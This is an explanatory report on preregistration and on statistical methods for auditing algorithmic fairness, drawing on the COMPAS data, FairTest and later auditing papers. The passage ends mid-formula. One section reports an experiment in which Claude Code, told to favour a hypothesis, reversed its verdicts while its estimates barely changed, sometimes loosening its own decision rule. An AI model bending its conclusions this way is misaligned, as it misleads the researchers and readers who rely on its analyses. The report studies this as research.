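A preregistered study can report significant results that were not themselves preregistered. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked psychological traits or symptoms to measurements of the brain. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of those, 21 (81%) reported at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest, but only 12 (46%) reported a significant link that had been preregistered. The significant links in the other nine had not been preregistered.

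Half of the studies that collected new data had 80 participants or fewer. With 80 participants, a test has about 43% power to detect a correlation of 0.2 and about 14% power to detect a correlation of 0.1, which Wacker and colleagues consider more realistic in most cases. Studies that small should often produce null results, so the 97% is hard to believe unless researchers ran many tests or chose among analyses. The 46% is closer to what I would expect without those practices, though 26 studies are too few to say much more.

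In 15 of the 26 preregistered studies, the authors had already collected at least some of the data when they registered. This is not necessarily cheating, because researchers can have data without having looked at them, but readers have only the authors' word that they had not looked. Six of these 15 studies found a significant preregistered effect, as did six of the other 11, so there is no sign here that early access to data made significant results more likely.

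### Whether readers give the label weight

Brodeur and colleagues suspect, though they have not measured it, that many economists treat a registration number as a mark of credibility without checking whether a plan came with it. Field and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this kind of trust in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*. They gave academics a description of a study and asked how much they trusted the result, varying whether the study was preregistered and whether the reader knew its author.

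Field and colleagues had to discard 68% of the completed responses because many participants had not taken in the information that was supposed to differ between the groups. The remaining sample was too small to detect a modest effect, so the result was inconclusive. The exclusions also suggest that many readers do not notice the label, at least in a short description they have no particular reason to care about.

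Citation counts are no better as a guide. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered articles averaged 18 citations, compared with 15 for unregistered ones, and received far more attention in the news and on social media. But the preregistered articles also appeared in more prominent journals, which would increase both citations and attention.

### When the subject is an AI model

Researchers who study human participants have to plan partly because each new attempt takes money and weeks of work. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that this constraint is missing from behavioural experiments on AI models, in which researchers give a model the kind of task that psychologists give to people. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and the versions that fail do not appear in the article.

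She demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, combining nine language models, three descriptions of the model's role, three distances between the arbitrary number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Human anchoring typically scores between 0.3 and 0.6 on her scale, but her results ran from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different companies and report that all of them show human-like anchoring. The agreement would only reflect which models the researcher chose, though it would look like a check on the finding.

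Vaccaro's remedy is a preregistration template in which researchers name the exact model version and settings, give the full text of every prompt, and say how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They also state which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, list every model they plan to test, and later report the results for all of them. Finally, they disclose how many prompt wordings they piloted, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Ordinary preregistrations usually omit this pilot history, so a researcher can try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked, and truthfully report that she followed her plan.

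Some economists who use AI models as stand-ins for people see little point in this. They write that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since anyone who doubts a result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the final version doesn't reveal the earlier versions, and that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search. She is right about the problem, but the template relies on researchers' honesty, because someone who has tried forty prompts can report only three. Vaccaro accepts this and argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

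Her evidence that preregistration already works is weaker than she suggests. She cites van den Akker and colleagues among those who found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies, but they found no significant difference in either.

### When an AI agent does the analysis

AI agents can now also take the researcher's place. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data from the 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent worked alone and started from scratch 20 times, each time writing a plan, running the analysis and writing a conclusion.

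The agents' estimates were mostly similar to those of the human teams. Both usually concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis: Claude Code supported it in 2 runs of 20 and Codex in 3. Claude Code ran far more analyses than it had planned, about 53 per run against a plan for about 20. (The human teams also exceeded their plans, by a factor of about 1.8.)

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the exercise with an instruction to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. They call this the "confirmatory" prompt, using the word to mean seeking confirmation, which is nearly the opposite of running a planned test.

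| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favour | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs that concluded in favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates changed little, by no more than chance could explain, although 20 runs were too few to rule out a modest shift. Claude Code's verdicts reversed, but someone who checked only its numbers would have thought that the instruction had almost no effect.

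The change came from runs in which Claude Code's plan had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans contained such a rule, compared with 8 of 20 under the favouring prompt. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under the favouring prompt ended in support for the hypothesis, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt. In a few other runs, the agent loosened its rule. In one, it set aside a non-significant test that its plan had made the main one and instead counted how many estimates pointed in the hypothesised direction.

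A milder prompt, in which the agents were told that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy, had much less effect. Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, which could easily be chance. Claude Code's verdicts reversed only when it was told outright to select favourable results. A human assistant might also follow such an order, but Breznau and colleagues didn't give their teams one, so there is no human result for comparison. The experiment also covers only one question, one data set and two agents that have since been replaced by newer models.

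An agent's work is hard to check because its plan and conclusion come from the same run under the same instruction. An auditor who compared the two would often have found no departure from the plan, because a plan that doesn't state which results would lead to which conclusion is compatible with any conclusion. If the librarian gave her 200 forms to an agent, she would need to write down beforehand which comparison counts and what result would make her give up the idea about commuters. She would also need to keep the prompt, because a reader could not tell from the plan, code and estimates alone what she had asked for.

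## Why are most data-driven fairness analyses exploratory?

A fairness analysis checks whether a model or decision rule works worse for some groups than for others. The analyst takes past decisions, divides the people by race, sex, age or some other attribute, and compares error rates or outcomes. She usually works with data collected for another purpose, and she chooses the groups and the measure of error while looking at those data. This makes her analysis exploratory under the 2012 definition, even if she suspected from the start that the model was unfair.

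A fairness analyst often has to explore the data because she wants to know which groups the model fails and cannot list them in advance. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for auditing models, mentions that practitioners want to find populations for which a model performs exceptionally badly.

### False positive rates and predictive values

Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score from 1 to 10, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who was arrested again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more and "reoffended" means a new arrest.

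| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants who reoffended | 461 | 505 |

The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk score, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

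The *positive predictive value*, which Ioannidis calculated for research findings, is the share of positive results that are correct. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) reoffended. By this metric, the score worked about equally well for both groups.

### The choices left open

An analyst who asks whether COMPAS is fair still has several decisions to make, and ProPublica's records allow more than one answer to each.

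- She has to choose the groups. ProPublica concentrated on black and white defendants, while *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used COMPAS data to study Hispanic defendants. Men and women would have made another story, since about 61% of men with a high score reoffended, against 48% of women. She could also combine attributes and look at, say, young black women.
- She has to choose a metric. Besides the three above, she could compare overall accuracy, or the share of each group with a higher-risk score.
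- She has to choose a threshold. ProPublica combined medium and high scores, but it could have counted only high ones.
- She has to decide which records to drop. ProPublica received scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 that officials had assessed before trial. It used 7,214 of those to calculate error rates (the table above shows only the 6,150 who were black or white) and 6,172 for a regression.
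- She needs a reference value. The false positive rate for black defendants is 21 points above the rate for white defendants but only 12.5 points above the rate for all defendants.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly. Six racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 48 subgroups. If an analyst tests each subgroup on one metric at an alpha of 0.05, and the metric's true value is the same in all of them, she should expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false positives.

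The average of 2.4 false alarms per audit does not depend on how much the groups overlap. If all 48 tests always gave the same answer, one audit in twenty would produce 48 false alarms and the rest none, which is the same average. If the tests were independent, about 91% of audits would produce at least one false alarm. Adding two more metrics and a second threshold would raise the number of tests to 288 and the expected number of false alarms to about 14.

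Small subgroups also make real disparities easy to miss. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 30% overall and 45% in a subgroup with 40 people who did not reoffend. A test at the 0.05 threshold would miss that disparity about half the time. If the analyst divided that threshold by 48 to prevent false alarms, she would miss it almost nine times in ten.

### Disparities hidden in combinations

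An analyst could shorten the list by checking race and sex separately and ignoring combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what she might miss. In an imagined population, half the people are men and half are black, and the two attributes are unrelated. A classifier gives a positive label to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else.

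| Share with a positive label | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can give positive labels at equal rates across races and across sexes, yet never give one to a black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can happen unintentionally.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether models that are fair on single attributes are also fair to subgroups defined by several attributes at once. They used four datasets, on passing the bar exam, income, student performance and violent crime in American communities. They trained models to have similar false positive rates across single attributes, then searched for subgroups the models treated unfairly. On three of the four datasets, these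 models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained to be fair to the subgroups directly. On the bar exam data, fairness on single attributes was enough.

Kearns and colleagues measured unfairness by multiplying a subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. A model of community crime trained without regard to fairness scored 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap for a subgroup containing a tenth of the population. They could reduce this to below 0.005, but doing so raised the model's error rate from 12% to 16%. The measure also gives little weight to small groups, so a 50-point gap for 1% of the population scores just 0.005.

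They also treated each dataset as if it were the whole population. Their results therefore show that the gaps exist in those records, but not which gaps would reappear in new ones. The student dataset has only 396 people, so some of its gaps are probably due to chance.

Combining ten yes-or-no attributes defines 1,024 groups, and combining twenty defines over a million. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed to estimate all the group averages to a given precision grows in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of groups, so twenty attributes need about twice as much data as ten. This works only if the analyst decides in advance what kind of subgroup counts. Otherwise she can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, a group she can define only after seeing the errors. Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier method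 that tried to audit all possible subgroups because it creates a severe multiple-testing problem.

Finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so auditors use shortcuts that may miss it and understate the largest disparity. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) nonetheless treats audits of groups defined by several attributes at once as a necessary complement to testing one attribute at a time.

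### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had set out to test for bias, but bias can be measured in several ways, and much of the public attention went to the gap in false positive rates, which were 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and is now called Equivant, replied with a critique arguing that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants, as the positive predictive values of 63% and 59% suggested. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

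The two metrics measure different things. A judge wants to know how often people with high scores reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. One person ProPublica interviewed said the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is its positive predictive value, then

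FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rate *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 46% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Northpointe could equalize either the predictive values or the error rates, but not both, unless the score predicted perfectly or the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

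The rates of reoffending are uncertain because ProPublica could count only arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, none of these metrics measures exactly what its name suggests. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when accurate data reflect real-world disparities. They add that if the data are also a biased selection, the comparison may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

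Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by combining medium and high scores. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that the company's own manual says both levels interest supervision agencies, and that the disparity was "starker" with high scores alone. At that threshold, the false positive rate was 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The disparity therefore grew as a ratio, from about two to about three, but shrank as a difference, from 21 to 11 percentage points.

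Neither side noticed a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019) pointed out in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had collected criminal records only up to 1 April 2016, so it could not have followed anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%.

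| | Black, original data | White, original data | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding held. The false positive rates involve only people who did not reoffend, so they did not change, and the false negative rates barely changed. Chance is also not a plausible explanation for the gap in false positive rates, which is about 13 times its standard error and would remain significant after a correction for thousands of tests.

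Northpointe's claim held up less well. The difference between the two predictive values just missed significance in the original data (p ≈ 0.052), but in the corrected data it is 6 points and significant (p ≈ 0.008). The values are still fairly close, and the difference disadvantages white defendants, whose higher-risk scores were wrong more often.

The least secure claim came from ProPublica's regression. Its reporters calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later offences. That figure depends on how the regression handles age, and under other plausible assumptions about how COMPAS uses age, the score does not necessarily depend on race.

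The disparity in error rates was real, at least in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, but calling it bias meant choosing between metrics, and no further analysis of these records could justify that choice. Barenstein writes that the dataset has become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers who reanalyse the same few thousand people can check the arithmetic, but they can't find out whether the disparity exists anywhere else. Most had not checked the arithmetic either, and the mistake went unreported for three years.

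### One model, many scores

Simson and two colleagues used *multiverse analysis* to measure how much these choices can matter. In this method from psychology, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run every combination and look at all the results.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, took the task of predicting which Americans under 65 with low incomes have public health insurance. They combined the options for nine design decisions, such as the type of model and whether to use race as an input, and trained 61,440 models. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, without changing the model or its predictions:

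- They compared either the white majority with everyone else combined, or every racial group with every other, taking the largest gap.
- They either kept or excluded certain racial groups in the test data.
- They used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens.

Simson and colleagues measured fairness by the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the false positive rate and one in the *true positive rate* (the share of people with insurance whom the model identifies). A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest gap possible. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. They examined two models closely. One scored 0.638 under their standard evaluation and the other scored 1.000, but both could score 0 under a different evaluation.

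Part of this spread is probably noise from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a group in the test data contains only one person without insurance, its false positive rate is either 0% or 100%, and that single prediction can push the model's score to 1. An analyst could avoid this by combining all the minority groups, but Simson and colleagues found that combining them can consistently hide unequal treatment of the minorities. She therefore has to accept some false alarms if she keeps the groups separate, or some false reassurance if she combines them.

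The grid of 28 evaluations matters more because researchers prepare their data in different ways, as Simson (2026) reports in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, a dissertation that includes the multiverse study. Published fairness studies often drop whole populations from a dataset without explaining how they prepared it, and those that do explain their preparation differ considerably in how they did it. In a case study, such differences significantly affected the fairness metrics.

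### Fairness hacking

A researcher who wants to publish a discovery is tempted to search for a significant result, while a company that audits its own model would often rather find no disparity. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone can use the choices left open in a fairness analysis to make a model look fair or unfair.

One way to get a desired result is to choose which groups to compare. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone. By chance, some attributes showed a large disparity and others showed none. A critic could report a few of the largest gaps as evidence of discrimination, and the developer could respond by listing attributes with no gap.

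Researchers can also choose the metric. Using data from an American medical spending survey, Meding and Hagendorff trained a model to predict health care use and compared black and white people on 12 metrics. Eight pointed to bias against black people and four to bias against white people. Some of those differences may be noise, but the COMPAS formula shows that collecting more data would not necessarily make the metrics agree. In a simulation with a very large difference in accuracy between two groups, three metrics detected no difference.

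Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they can't say either side did it intentionally. Without evidence of intent, "disagreement about metrics" is a better description.

They recommend correcting for the number of attributes, but this can also hide a disparity. In the medical data, the model's true positive rate differed between black and white people by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval included zero, though an 8-point gap in the share of each group predicted to use a lot of care remained significant. The correction makes sense if the analyst was searching all 134 attributes. But if she had a good reason to ask about race, a developer could add irrelevant attributes to the audit until the disparity was no longer significant,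 and describe this as statistical caution.

*Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues against interpreting a passed fairness test as a certificate that a system is fair. Whether an audit reports no disparity or a striking one, readers therefore need to know which groups and metrics the analyst tried and how large a disparity the audit could have detected.

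Meding and Hagendorff advise analysts either to choose the sensitive attributes before looking at the data or to label the study "explanatory", by which they evidently mean exploratory, since they cite Tukey. They think the label is less useful when the analyst has searched through metrics, because metrics reflect different ideas of fairness and can give contradictory results. They say she should then justify her choice of metric on ethical grounds and, if she reports the others, explain why she dismissed their results.

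## How can a fairness finding be confirmed?

An analyst who suspects that a model treats some group badly can confirm it by first choosing the group, the metric and the size of gap that would matter, then testing for that gap in records she did not use when forming the suspicion. Auditors can rarely run a new survey, but they often have enough past decisions to explore one part of the data and test on the rest.

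An auditor can *flag* a group by declaring that its disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. An auditor can also *certify* a group by declaring, with a stated error rate, that its disparity is within the tolerance. Small groups often receive neither label because there is too little data.

### Searching one half and testing the other

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built FairTest, a tool that lets software developers check their own programs for unfair effects. The developer supplies users' records, including protected attributes such as race or income, other attributes such as state or occupation, and the program's decision for each user. FairTest then works in four steps.

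1. It divides the records into a training set and a test set.
2. In the training set, it looks for groups in which the protected attribute and the outcome are strongly linked. It tries dividing the users by each attribute in turn and keeps the division whose parts show the strongest link on average. It repeats this within each part, which produces a tree of ever narrower groups, and drops groups of fewer than 100 people.
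3. In the test set, it calculates a p-value and a confidence interval for each group in the tree. It corrects them with the Holm–Bonferroni method, a slightly more lenient version of dividing alpha by the number of tests.
4. It discards groups with a corrected p-value above 0.05 and ranks the others by the lower end of the interval for the strength of the link. It reports a narrow group only if the link there is stronger than in the wider groups that contain it.

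The correction needs to cover only the groups in the tree, which can be a small fraction of those an analyst could define. The tree would catch the classifier that favoured black men and white women, because dividing by sex exposes a complete racial gap among men. But it would miss a gap that appeared only after dividing by sex and age together, because neither division alone would strengthen the link and the search would stop at the first step.

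Tramèr and colleagues tested the tool on about a million synthetic users, after planting disparities in ten groups. It reliably found strong disparities affecting a few hundred people and weaker ones in larger groups, and it reported only disparities they had planted.

A developer who sees a report usually wants to investigate further, but the test set is no longer independent of the questions that the report suggested. FairTest therefore requires her to specify at the start how many investigations she plans, and it sets aside a separate test set for each. This is cruder than the reusable holdout but doesn't require adding noise to the answers. In a simulated pricing example, FairTest reported 21 groups when the developer planned one investigation, 15 for two and 13 for three. The most affected group was the same each time.

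### Tiny p-values and tiny gaps

The pricing example imitates a scheme that the *Wall Street Journal* found at the office retailer Staples, which often offered online discounts to customers living within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar rule to simulated customers drawn from US census data and tested whether people earning under $50,000 were more likely to pay the high price. The figures below come from the test set.

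| Group | People | High price, under $50,000 | High price, $50,000 or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 494,436 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| White Californians | 23,532 | 7.8% | 4.4% | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Black men in New York | 2,198 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Nationally, both figures round to 6% and differ by about half a percentage point. The p-value is still tiny because, with half a million people, that gap is about seven times its standard error. With 1,000 people in each income group, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.65.

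The gap among black men in New York is seven times as wide as the national one, but its p-value is more than 200,000 times larger because the group is much smaller. An auditor who ranked groups by p-value would therefore put the national result above New York's. FairTest avoids this by ranking groups by the strength of the link. White Californians rank first because their gap is both wide and precisely measured.

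The national result shows that the two rates differ, but few people doubted that they would differ at least slightly. With enough records, a test of the hypothesis "no gap at all" will reject it for almost every model. To find out whether a gap is large enough to act on, an auditor has to test it against a tolerance.

### Flagging groups beyond a tolerance

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define the disparity of a group *G* as

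disparity(*G*) = average of the metric in *G* − reference value.

For false positives, the metric is 1 if a person who did not reoffend has a higher-risk score and 0 otherwise. The reference value is the false positive rate among all defendants. Black defendants in ProPublica's data have a disparity of 12.5 points. The auditor needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people outside the training data, so she can audit a model whose workings the company keeps secret.

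To flag groups, she chooses a tolerance and calculates for each group

p = 1 − Φ((disparity − tolerance) / standard error).

Suppose a group includes 100 people who did not reoffend, and its false positive rate is 12.5 percentage points above the overall rate, with a standard error of 5 points. The disparity is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so a test against zero gives a p-value of 0.006. The p-value rises to 0.07 if the test allows a tolerance of 5 points, because the disparity is 1.5 standard errors above that tolerance.

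Cherian and Candès estimate the standard error with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the disparity, repeat this hundreds of times and measure how much it varies. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values to limit the expected share of false flags among all flags.

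They prove that this works in large samples if the reference value is known and either the groups don't overlap or the metric is yes-or-no. In practice the reference value is usually an estimate, but in their trials on Californian income data the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit.

The main example is an audit of COMPAS, which covered 6,781 defendants in ProPublica's data. It grouped them by combinations of race, sex and age group, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points above the average false positive rate and a false discovery rate of 10%. (The article gives the number of groups as 58 in its introduction and 48 in its results, apparently for the same audit. Using one number instead of the other would change the cut-offs by about a fifth.) Among black defendants, the audit flagged the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their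 race or sex.

The audit suggests that age matters as well as race. An analyst who compared only black and white defendants would have missed this. Young defendants could have a higher false positive rate simply because more of them reoffend, since Chouldechova's formula applies to age groups too.

Cherian and Candès also looked for groups whose positive predictive value, the metric that COMPAS's makers preferred, was at least 5 points below average. They flagged three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one disparity among white women under 25. The 10% limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list of flags, not to the most striking one.

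### Certifying a group

Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certifying a group as safe than for raising an alarm, because they think a false certification does more harm than a false alarm. Certification requires all the bounds in an audit to be correct at once, with a probability of, say, 95%.

They again use the bootstrap. In each resample, they calculate how far every group's disparity has moved from its value in the original data and record the largest movement. After several hundred resamples, they set the margin at the value that 95% of these largest movements stay below. In those resamples, the margin covers every group because it covers the one that moved most.

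A single margin for every group would be useless in practice, because estimates for tiny groups vary so much that the margin would have to be huge. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each movement by the size of the group before comparing them. For groups above a chosen size, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, as an ordinary confidence interval does. Below that size, it widens much faster as groups get smaller. If the threshold is 1% of the records, a group with 0.25% gets a margin eight times as wide as the ordinary rule would give.

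Small groups are therefore hard to certify. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 30% overall and exactly 30% in a group with 40 people who did not reoffend. Even if the auditor looked at no other group, the upper bound on this group's disparity would be about 12 points, so she could neither flag the group nor certify that its rate is within 5 points of the overall rate.

The 95% guarantee also depends on having a large sample. In simulations by Cherian and Candès, bounds designed to all be correct 90% of the time were all correct 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 records and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600.

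An audit can cover many groups. In one example, Cherian and Candès examined a method that gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked it on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input variable and could say with 95% confidence that, on every interval of length 1, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time. The theory also covers infinitely many groups, provided the auditor restricts them in advance to a simple kind, such as intervals or rectangles.

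Their flagging method needs a finite list of groups. For an unlimited collection, they suggest following FairTest by growing a tree on one part of the records, treating its end points as the groups, and using the other part to decide which to flag.

### What the 2026 methods add

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with *empirical likelihood*. This method starts with equal weights on every record and measures how far the weights would have to change for the group's disparity to equal a proposed value. The values that require only small changes are plausible, and together they form a confidence interval. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the data's distribution.

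*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares empirical likelihood with the bootstrap in simulations. The 95% confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of cases, against 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 records, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 with empirical likelihood and about two seconds with a simplified version. For the bootstrap, the paper seems to have used the most basic of Cherian and Candès's procedures, without the scaling that makes it practical for small groups.

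The paper's certification is weaker, though, because Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a difference from zero. An auditor can therefore obtain a certificate by collecting too little data. About half the time, a test would miss the 15-point disparity in the group of 40 people described earlier, and the model would be certified as fair. Cherian and Candès's bounds avoid this problem because they widen when there is less data, which makes a certificate harder to get.

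The second paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), bases the choice of test on which mistake an auditor most wants to avoid. A regulator about to accuse a company needs few false accusations, while a hospital looking for early signs of trouble may prefer false alarms to missed problems. The paper offers a strict test for making accusations and two more sensitive tests for catching problems early. It uses "violation certification" for what this report calls flagging.

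One simulation divided 1,000 records among 26 groups, and half of the groups violated the tolerance. The strict test found 19% of the violations, and on average 4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive test found 58%, but on average 16% of its flags were false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so that any flag was a mistake, the sensitive test raised at least one flag in 90 of 100 audits and the strict test did so in 5.

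Raising the strict test's alpha is simpler than using the most sensitive test and may work better. By the formulas in Tang and colleagues' article, the most sensitive test flags 12.6% of groups exactly at the tolerance. In large samples, it flags a group two standard errors beyond the tolerance 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the strict test. With its alpha raised to 12.6%, the strict test would flag such a group 80% of the time. It would also stop flagging groups well within the tolerance as data accumulate. The sensitive test would still flag 5% of them however much data there is, because part of its statistic compares two halves of the same group, which gives no information about the disparity.

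Tang and colleagues also show how much a verdict depends on the tolerance. In the COMPAS data, they found with 90% confidence that the positive predictive value was at least 2.5 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. This lower bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3 points. They present it as a stronger result than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès had obtained.

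That improvement is doubtful. Cherian and Candès used a different selection of records, and the 2.5 figure follows from ProPublica's counts only if the value for white defendants, 59.1%, is known exactly. That value is an estimate from 854 people, with a larger standard error than the value for black defendants. Allowing for its error lowers the bound to about 1.3 points, or about 0.6 at 95% confidence, which is below even the 1-point tolerance. The method assumes that error in this reference value is negligible, which also explains why the first paper's 95% interval excludes zero although an ordinary comparison of the two groups just misses significance.

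Accurate records matter more than any of these refinements. Both papers use ProPublica's file with the mistake that Barenstein found in 2019, which no confidence interval could have revealed. Correcting it widens the gap from about 4 points to 6.

### Models that change and data that keep arriving

Companies often retrain a model after an audit and want to know whether the new version is fairer. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study audits that run the old and new versions on the same fresh records and compare the gaps between two groups. They measure the size of each version's gap, ignoring its direction, and average the change over several reporting periods.

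Ignoring the direction of a gap biases the estimate. If two groups have identical true positive rates, samples will still show a gap one way or the other, and because its size is never below zero, these chance gaps don't cancel out. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups and the new one has 50% and 55%, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the audit will on average show a false gap of 2 points for the old model and report growth of only about 3. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but leaves it centred on 3, so an auditor would be more confident in a wrong figure.

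The auditor's choice of interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and calculated two standard bootstrap intervals for each. The *percentile* interval takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. The *basic* interval is its mirror image around the original estimate, so the two have the same width. An audit reached a conclusion if the interval showed that the gap had grown by more than half a point, shrunk by more than half a point, or changed by half a point or less.

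| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |

The basic interval reached a conclusion five times as often as the other interval, so an auditor who likes clear answers would choose it. But about 10% of its conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the other, and 13 of them were that the gap had shrunk when it had not. An auditor who calculates both intervals and reports the more decisive one is searching for a result, even if the test data are fresh. Ceross and Zhu call their simulations exploratory, and the basic interval may do better elsewhere.

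A model in use makes new decisions every day, and an auditor wants to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. If she runs an ordinary test every week until it is significant, she will eventually find a fair model unfair, for the same reason that psychologists who kept checking their data got too many false positives. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a test that lets her check as often as she likes without raising the risk of a false positive.

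She starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the model treats group A worse than group B. Each round, she takes one new person from each group and multiplies her money by

1 + λ × (outcome for A − outcome for B),

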